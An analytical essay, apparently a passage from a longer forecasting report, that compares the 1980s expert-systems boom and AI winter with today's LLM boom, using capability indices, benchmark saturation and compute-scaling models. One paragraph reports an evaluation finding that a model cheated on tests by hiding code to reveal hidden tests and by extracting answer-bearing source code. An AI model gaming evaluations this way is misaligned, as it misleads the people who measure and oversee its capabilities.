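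Business customers had found that a shell was of little use without rules, and writing the rules was the expensive part. The finished systems were also brittle. They did well on routine cases but could give bizarre answers to slightly unusual ones, and they couldn't learn from their mistakes. Even a system that worked might not save much. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it did little to make doctors more productive. By the early 1990s companies were starting to abandon expert systems.

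McDermott's scenario largely came true. The best-known expert system companies no longer exist, but they lasted much longer than five years. By Senator's account, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation survived until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp until it sold its assets in 2019.

Relational databases reached the market at about the same time as expert systems and in much the same way. They too began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, became prototypes in universities and company laboratories, and then went on sale through startups. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, so businesses in the 1980s were still willing to buy ambitious new software from academics. Haigh attributes the different outcome for expert systems to the skills they required, which most customers struggled to develop.

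Senator's first lesson from the episode is that AI researchers should be more careful about what they claim. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, also treated winters as preventable in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008). He asked whether AI was headed for another one and answered, "Not if we take action now." More modest promises would probably have made the fall in the 1980s less severe. But they would not have made 6,200 rules easier to maintain, and researchers had no control over the price of Sun workstations or the federal budget.

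### What continued during the slump

Universities changed less than the market did. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) finds no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left for other fields in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. According to *A History of AI*, Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, later recalled that no company would hire people who had worked in the field.

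Meanwhile, speech recognition was improving quickly. IBM had been working on it since the 1970s with a statistical method. Its researchers used a large body of text, rather than rules of grammar, to estimate how likely one word was to follow another, and the program used those estimates to decide which word a speaker had probably said. Much of the text, about 100 million words, came from legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, based on the same approach, could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer.

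IBM extended its statistical methods to machine translation in the late 1980s, with results Haigh calls spectacular. By about 1992, similar methods had replaced handwritten rules in much of language processing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published his main book on Bayesian networks in 1988. These networks represent how strongly one fact bears on another and update probabilities as evidence comes in. They gave AI a principled way to handle uncertainty, whereas expert systems had used more or less arbitrary confidence scores.

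Research on neural networks continued mostly outside the AI establishment. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Researchers at Bell Labs trained such networks on US Postal Service data to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used their technology. Most of this work went under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s, but today's frontier models descend from them.

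Some of the slump was therefore a change of vocabulary. Even the rule-based approach carried on as "business logic", and Oracle built rule processing into its database software. Measuring the winter by how often people used the words "artificial intelligence" or "expert system" overstates how far the work declined. But funding did fall for much of the field, and relabelling can't explain the scarcer grants or the losses of the Lisp machine makers.

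### Whether capability stalled

AI kept advancing in the 1990s. Speech recognition, translation and handwriting recognition all improved, and in 1997 an IBM computer beat the world chess champion. But the attempt to get broad competence out of handwritten rules stalled. The largest such attempt was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s to give computers common sense. He estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years to write down enough knowledge for the system to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling his vision.

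This evidence is biased because historians tend to remember the research that later succeeded. No general index of AI capability covers the period, so it is hard to tell whether progress was much slower than it would have been with continued funding. However, Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones, so the slump may have helped some of the research that mattered most later.

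AI research survived the slump partly because it could draw on resources that AI funding didn't pay for. IBM and Bell Labs had their own budgets. Above all, computers kept getting cheaper because businesses and households bought them for other reasons, so a method that needed a mainframe in 1984 could run on a personal computer fifteen years later. Frontier developers now rely much more on hardware made and bought specifically for AI, so a collapse in investment could affect capability more than the 1990s slump did.

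### Senator's three endings

Senator's paper is a direct comparison of the expert systems boom with the present one in large language models (LLMs), the models behind today's chatbots. To show how fast LLMs took over AI research, he counted the papers at the AAAI's annual conference with the term in their titles. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The first conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title. (The conference has grown enormously since then, so the counts exaggerate the difference in the share of researchers involved.)

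Senator describes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment**: inflated expectations go unmet, research funding dries up, companies shut down their projects, and people avoid the word "AI". He puts expert systems here.
- **Realism**: the bubble deflates slowly, people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component among many in larger systems.
- **Explosion**: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

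He thinks a soft landing is by far the most likely outcome, and hopes for it, but doesn't rule out the others. He says funding could also collapse if companies race to release AI products without understanding the risks, and a disaster follows that leads to heavy regulation. That kind of winter could begin while the technology was still improving.

The endings can overlap, because a technology can do everything its supporters promised and still leave investors with heavy losses. Senator concedes that his own example, the internet, had growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) makes the point with Cisco, which sold computer networking equipment. Cisco briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, it was no longer in the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown.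 American railways similarly transformed the country in the late 19th century, while European investors paid for far too many of them.

A more serious limitation is that Senator sets aside the technical arguments about LLMs to concentrate on history, including whether LLMs can reason and whether developers will stop them from making things up. The answers largely determine which ending will come about, so he can describe the possible endings but can't estimate how likely each one is. He was also writing soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so his claims about the limits of scaling are based only on the models he had seen by then.

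### Who pays, and what they get for it

Far more money is invested in AI now than was invested in expert systems. Senator cites an estimate of about a billion dollars of investment in expert systems in 1985, or roughly three billion in 2024 prices. He compares this with the 252 billion dollars of corporate investment in AI that Stanford's AI Index reports for 2024. The figures don't cover exactly the same kinds of spending, but differences in definition can't explain a gap of about eighty times. A sudden withdrawal of investment could therefore do far more damage now, though the size of the gap is little guide to how likely a withdrawal is.

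Private funding makes AI less vulnerable to a hostile funding agency but more vulnerable to impatient shareholders. People often cite it as a reason that AI is safer from a collapse now. Kahn uses this argument against the comparison with the 1970s, where it works well because a single change in government policy could then ruin a laboratory. The argument is much weaker against a comparison with the 1980s, because private customers and investors paid for much of that boom and left when the products disappointed them.

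Widespread adoption did little to protect the expert systems industry either. Senator reports that 78% of organisations now use AI for at least one function, but nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 once said they had deployed expert systems. Such surveys count a company trying out one small program the same as one that depends on the technology. Both Senator and Kahn cite an MIT study in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed. That sounds a lot like the 1980s, although a failed pilot costs much less than a failed department, and nobody has a comparable failure rate for early expert systems.

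The stronger difference is the customers. Expert systems were products for organisations, while ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by Kahn's count in 2025. Many of those users pay nothing, and whether revenue can support the current level of spending is a separate question. But people can use ChatGPT without hiring a knowledge engineer or persuading a manager to start an AI group, and the expert systems industry had no consumer product on that scale.

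Customers also have less upkeep to do than they did with expert systems, when each had to keep its own rules up to date. The developer of a frontier model pays for retraining and spreads the cost over all its users, so customers can often switch to a better model without rewriting anything. Of the causes of the 1980s bust, upkeep probably applies least today, though companies still have to connect models to their own data, check the output and fix what breaks. Models are much more flexible than expert systems, but they can still fail on unusual cases, and a company that needs people to check every answer may save as little as a hospital did with a diagnosis program.

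### Special hardware and a single technique

Today's data centres could meet the same fate as the Lisp machine. Companies are spending enormous sums on specialised chips, but Kahn points out that several startups have built small models that reproduce many of the abilities of large ones. Some may be small enough to run on a phone. If that continues, he suggests, hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres could prove unnecessary.

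The hardware half of the analogy is weak. Lisp machines lost because they sold in far smaller numbers than their rivals. Today's AI chips sell in huge volumes, and some of the world's most valuable companies make them. As Senator observes, they are also part of ordinary computing infrastructure, which Lisp machines never were. A cheaper general-purpose chip could still overtake them, but its makers wouldn't start with the sales advantage that Sun had.

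The other half is more plausible, but it would lead to a winter without stalling progress. Cheaper workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines but helped people who wrote AI software. If efficient small models made today's data centres look excessive, the owners could lose a fortune while everyone else got more capability for their money. The leading developers might use the spare computing power to train better models, if they could still afford to run the data centres.

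The two periods look more alike in their dependence on a single technique. AI teaching in the 1980s was almost entirely about symbols and rules. The standard textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, and its main competitor, by Elaine Rich, dismissed them in two sentences. LLMs dominate research in a similar way today. On the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made a complaint that would fit into current arguments about scaling. He said that people saw some working systems and concluded that all they needed was more of the same, 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames (structured descriptions of objects and events).

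But adding rules and adding compute have had different results. Each new rule took skilled human work and made the others harder to maintain. A neural network learns from data, so developers can enlarge it without writing down what it should know, and larger training runs have produced better models across many subjects at once. Those gains may not continue, and a field that relies on one technique is in trouble if they stop. In the 1990s the replacement for expert systems came from people mainstream AI had largely ignored. Senator lists possible successors to today's technique, including systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic and chips modelled more closely on the brain. Whether any of them could take over quickly depends partly on who is still funding them when they are needed.

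### What one or two winters can support as a base rate

Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar circumstances. The first difficulty in finding one for AI winters is that writers disagree on how many there have been. Haigh counts one and Senator counts two. Kahn counts three, because he includes the disputed winter of the 1970s and treats the decline of neural networks after the late 1980s as a separate winter, even though it overlapped with the expert systems slump.

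Suppose that winters start at random and at a constant rate. If $k$ of them began in the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, the chance that another begins within any given five years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-5k/70}$$

This comes to about 7% for one past winter, 13% for two and 19% for three. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few events. A 95% confidence interval for the rate gives roughly 0.2% to 33% for one winter, and 4% to 47% for three.

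The formula's assumption that winters start at random is also wrong. They follow booms, and AI is in a very large one. A forecaster could instead ask how many past AI booms ended in a winter. The answer is one out of one on Haigh's count and three out of three on Kahn's. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 67% for Haigh's count and 80% for Kahn's. But these percentages don't show when a winter would start, and the calculation is close to circular, because people usually identify a past boom by the bust that ended it. A period when interest rose and then merely levelled off would be unlikely to be counted as a boom.

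Forecasters can therefore derive a probability of 7% or 80% from the same few events, depending on how they group them. The record also comes mostly from the United States and Britain. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so even the undisputed winter did not reach every country.

Expert warnings don't improve the estimate much. The warning of 1984 came true within about five years, although the man who gave it thought a winter was unlikely. In August 2025 newspapers were asking whether a winter had arrived, but more than a year later investors were still paying very high prices for AI companies. Hendler was worried about another winter in 2008, only four years before a neural network called AlexNet easily won a major image recognition contest and set off the present boom. Haigh reckons the previous winter wasn't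 over when Hendler wrote.

History offers no clear precedent for a stall in AI progress. In the one winter that everybody accepts, AI systems kept improving at several important tasks, so a forecaster who expects funding to collapse can't assume that capabilities would stop improving too. But one case is weak evidence, and researchers in the 1990s could do important work on computers that almost anyone could buy.

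## The measured pace of progress from 2023 to 2026

The present AI boom has two measures of progress that cover many kinds of task, which the 1990s lacked. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's time horizons shows a slowdown between 2023 and the autumn of 2026. Progress sped up during 2024, and the ECI has risen at a steady rate since. But in 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure the newest models properly. AI agents also do much worse on real research work than on tests that a computer can mark.

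### The ECI frontier

The table lists some of the models that set ECI records, from Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed to set the scale.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
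| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score rose most slowly at the start of the period. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. By December 2024 the best score had risen by 16 points, though in February someone following only the best models could reasonably have concluded that AI had stalled.

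Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 to find out when the pace changed. The bend fit best at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, so the increase is fairly secure. The date of the change is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

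A bent line has two more adjustable numbers than a straight one, so it will always fit at least as well. Epoch AI allowed for this with the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted line. Lower is better. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent one 43.6. Since $e^{(48.8-43.6)/2}$ is about 13.5, the evidence favours the bend by roughly 13 to 1. That is good but not overwhelming, and this analysis did not try a smooth curve that steepens gradually.

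Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and scored them on how well they predicted the rest. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether progress jumped once or has been accelerating all along.

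In Epoch AI's data to September, the rates were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The rate also hasn't fallen since reasoning models appeared. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

Shorter flat spells still occur. After GPT-5, the record rose by only 0.3 points in the 103 days before Gemini 3 Pro. In the summer of 2026, no model beat Claude Fable 5 for 86 days, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all released new ones. That spell ended on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167, slightly above the trend's prediction of 165.3 for that date. A summer without a new record is therefore poor evidence of a stall. The trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a new record, so a top score still at 167 on that date would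 be low but within the range.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 5.2 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. The figures suggest a modest gain in capability and a large drop in price within eleven weeks, though they are no substitute for an independent index.

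### Whether the pace rose again after October 2025

Some evidence points to a second acceleration, at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's main result, that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

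The result depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and that a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier does.

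The estimate also includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks progress is speeding up, but he accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The steady ECI frontier fits that reading, so the case for a second acceleration at the public frontier is weak. But METR's whole range of estimates is above 1, which gives no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic.

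### Time horizons and the limits of the task suite

The time horizon, the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, has grown even more. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. It put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 3 hours 34 minutes, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards. Later readings show slower growth, with a doubling time of about four months, the figure that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original plot.

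Part of the disagreement comes from choosing different starting dates, and part from the uncertainty in the individual estimates. On its older tasks, METR had given GPT-5 only 2 hours 17 minutes. In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the trend doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4.9 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of October, gives that estimate a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That interval is wide, but much narrower than the one on METR's older tasks.

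The next models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR's tracker lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable, and the formula behind the horizon shows why. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that each take a person eight hours, and success falls off with length as in the earlier worked example. A model with a true horizon of 32 hours should pass about 7.7 of the ten, and one with a horizon of 64 hours about 8.6. One lucky run, or one task with a faulty marking script, can therefore double the estimate. Telling the two models apart reliably would require tasks long enough that both often fail. By February, METR (2026) was describing its suite as "nearly saturated".

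In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. Counting them as failures shows less progress than counting them as successes, and neither choice measures how well the model would have done without cheating.

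METR has since relied on other tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks over ten working days, including a budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new plot. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The use of estimates matters because METR's earlier results rested mostly on timing people at work.

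### How quickly hard tests ran out

By Epoch AI's estimate, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, and recent ones have been at the faster end of that range.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the two scores come from different versions of the test, but removing or repairing faulty problems couldn't by itself explain such a large rise.

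ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a model picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. At its release in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, using fewer actions than human solvers on most levels. However, that score depended on a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that rival developers could not use. On the foundation's neutral harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which left plenty of room for improvement. This lower score is the one to compare with other models, because comparing scores from different harnesses could exaggerate or hide progress.

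Once models approach 100% on a benchmark, further progress barely raises their scores. On the invented benchmark from the explanation of the ECI, with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 160 should score 98.2%, and one with an ECI of 170 should score 99.8%. That ten-point difference in ECI represents more than eight months of progress at the current rate, but it adds less than two percentage points to the score. If a few answers in the marking key are wrong, even that gain disappears, and the scores look the same as they would in a stall.

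Rapid saturation of a test shows only that models improved at the tasks it contains, which may be narrower than its name suggests. The ARC Prize organisers cautioned that their closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

### Two earlier claims of a stall

In late 2024, press reports claimed that larger pre-training runs were bringing weak returns. The reports relied mostly on unnamed people at the developers, who described models that outsiders could not yet test. They were at least partly right about pre-training. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last big non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025, five points below o1, a reasoning model it had released two months earlier.

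AI as a whole was not stalling, although many readers took the reports to mean that it was. The best model available in November 2024 scored 136.6. A year later the record was 153.1, a gain of about 16 points, which is more than the frontier usually gains in a year. Even the older type of model was not visibly slowing at the time. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, the best score among such models rose at about 11 points a year, compared with about 3 in the 15 months after GPT-4. These scores don't refute the original reports, which were about how much improvement a given increase in compute produced. Scores over time can't isolate the effect of compute, because developers were also changing their methods and data.

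The second claim followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when newspapers asked whether a new winter had begun. Many people had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. GPT-5 beat the previous ECI record by 2.5 points, almost exactly what the trend implies for that date. It scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, but the last step looked small because o1, o3 and other models had already achieved most of that gain in stages.

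tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for GPT-5 on the forum LessWrong. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. One commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, which projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Another pointed out that the best score on a popular programming benchmark was 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of the month.

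These commenters were saying that progress was slower than one unusually fast forecast, a much weaker claim than that it had stalled. They were right about the four-hour mark, but the delay was only a few months. According to Naam, METR's 80% horizon reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is approximate. By August 2026 the ECI record was 12.5 points above GPT-5.

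People who suspected a stall in autumn 2025 had some evidence, because the record had been flat. In mid-November it was still only 150.3, slightly below the range Epoch AI's trend implied for a new leading model. Gemini 3 Pro came out a few days later, and by mid-December GPT-5.2 Pro had brought the record back to the trend line.

### Measures that look flatter

WeirdML V2, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's April report, showed steady improvement but no acceleration. A single straight line fitted its results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions, which may explain the lack of acceleration. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

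The other three measures are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests support the warning, though they measured the level of ability and reveal little about its rate of change. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. A test on which every model scores zero can miss progress, as a saturated test can, because models can improve a good deal before any of them produces something useful.

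The best evidence for a slowdown comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company published how often its agents succeeded at its researchers' real tasks from January to July, and the writer Ramez Naam read the rates as flat. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described the same figures as generally rising. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human help.

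OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, makes "flat" hard to defend. Between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Naam now makes a different case, based on the length of task that agents can do with 80% success. He calculates that this is only about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents, after a generous adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google's. An estimate based on METR's benchmark and the ECI would be 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

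A low level is not a slowdown, and Google has published figures for only one period, so they have no trend. But Naam's point about growth at OpenAI is a real one, and OpenAI's percentages suggest an explanation. Treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, which are their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's curve to each month's pair of success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two points are the bare minimum for fitting such a curve, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the data, so these are illustrations rather than measurements. (The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is probably partly luck, given his adjustment.)

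On these figures, the agents got much better at finishing long jobs some of the time, but not much more reliable on short ones. METR's 50% and 80% horizons, by contrast, have usually risen together. One possible reason is that researchers give the agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Another is that real jobs fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, such as a vague request or a broken tool.

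Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Companies that can check an agent's work and try again have gained much more since March than those that need the first attempt to be right.

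## Limits on compute, data and returns to scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen at a steady rate since 2024, but developers had to multiply their inputs every year to keep it rising. Bengio and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. At that pace, the largest runs in 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they do now. Progress could therefore slow if developers could no longer multiply their inputs, even if their methods still worked. How much it slowed would depend on how much each extra unit of compute improves capabilities, and on whether better algorithms or automated research could make up for the missing compute.

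### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

As developers train models with more compute, the models' errors in predicting text fall along a curve called a power law:

$$L = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the part of the error that training can remove, $C$ is compute, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Under a power law, each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor divides $L$ by a fixed factor. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate from a standard estimate of the curve that halving $L$ takes about 90 times as much compute. Halving it twice takes about 8,100 times as much. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would get one halving about every 2.8 years from compute alone.

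The ECI shows the same pattern in a different form. It rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Progress therefore slows sharply if a developer adds the same amount of compute each year. For example, if a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds four units a year, the second year's gain on the index is only about 37% of the first year's, and the third year's is about 23% of the first year's.

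Some users would notice such a slowdown more than others. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. The agent's success rate can't go above 100%, so larger models eventually make little difference to that engineer. The other wants agents to work alone for as long as possible, and the length of a task has no upper limit. The first engineer could think AI had stalled while the second was still seeing large gains.

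### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They used two equations. The first is

$$Y = F(AC)$$

where $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is a number for the quality of the algorithms. Doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling compute, and the product $AC$ is known as effective compute. $F$ is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

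$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is the compute that developers use for experiments, and $\lambda$ sets how much it helps to run more experiments. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage improvement in the algorithms takes more experimental compute than the last, because ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that algorithms grow at a percentage rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For that rate to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so algorithms end up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of experimental compute. Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at a rate $g$, and that the horizon is a power law in effective compute with exponent $\gamma$. The horizon then grows at the rate

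$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $g$ is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Better algorithms don't reduce this slowdown, because in this model they come from experiments that also need compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from earlier work on OpenAI. The multiplier is then about 0.89, so if compute doubled every six months, the horizon would double in just under seven. They also added human researchers as a second input, since OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With staff included, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the extra staff made little difference.

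The result depends on $\gamma$ being constant. To test that, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their training methods but differ in size, so if $\gamma$ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit.

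The line flattened somewhat at the top. All the Llama models had trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for the compute it used. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949 but didn't remove all of the flattening. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, and both model families date from 2024, before reasoning models became common.

The forecast used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability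 increases from two years to seven.

### What has happened to the model since

The original trend in the forecast was a doubling every seven months. Recent readings of METR's data are closer to four months, which changes the dates a lot. A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours, the least that METR credited to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, takes about 3.4 doublings:

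$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$$

At four months per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in about 13.5 months, in mid-2027. If the growth rate halved immediately, it would take 27 months, until mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than 2029, the original forecast without any slowdown. On the faster trend, AI would reach one-month tasks before OpenAI's projected slowdown began, so the paper's best-known result is probably out of date. The slowdown would instead delay longer tasks.

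The faster trend is also a problem for the model itself. If the horizon's growth is always proportional to that of compute, shortening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to grow 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. A single rate for the whole period gives no sign of the required acceleration. But a leading developer's research compute could have grown faster than the world's total stock, so the estimate doesn't conclusively refute the model.

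A likelier explanation is that developers found new ways to use compute. The model's data include compute for training and experiments but not the compute AI models use while answering, which is large for reasoning models. Developers also began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, previously a tiny part of training. The proportional rule may therefore work reasonably well while methods change gradually but fail when a new one arrives. It remains useful as a conditional forecast. If compute growth halves and there is no comparable change in methods, progress should slow by roughly half, which is well short of a stall.

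### Power, memory and construction time

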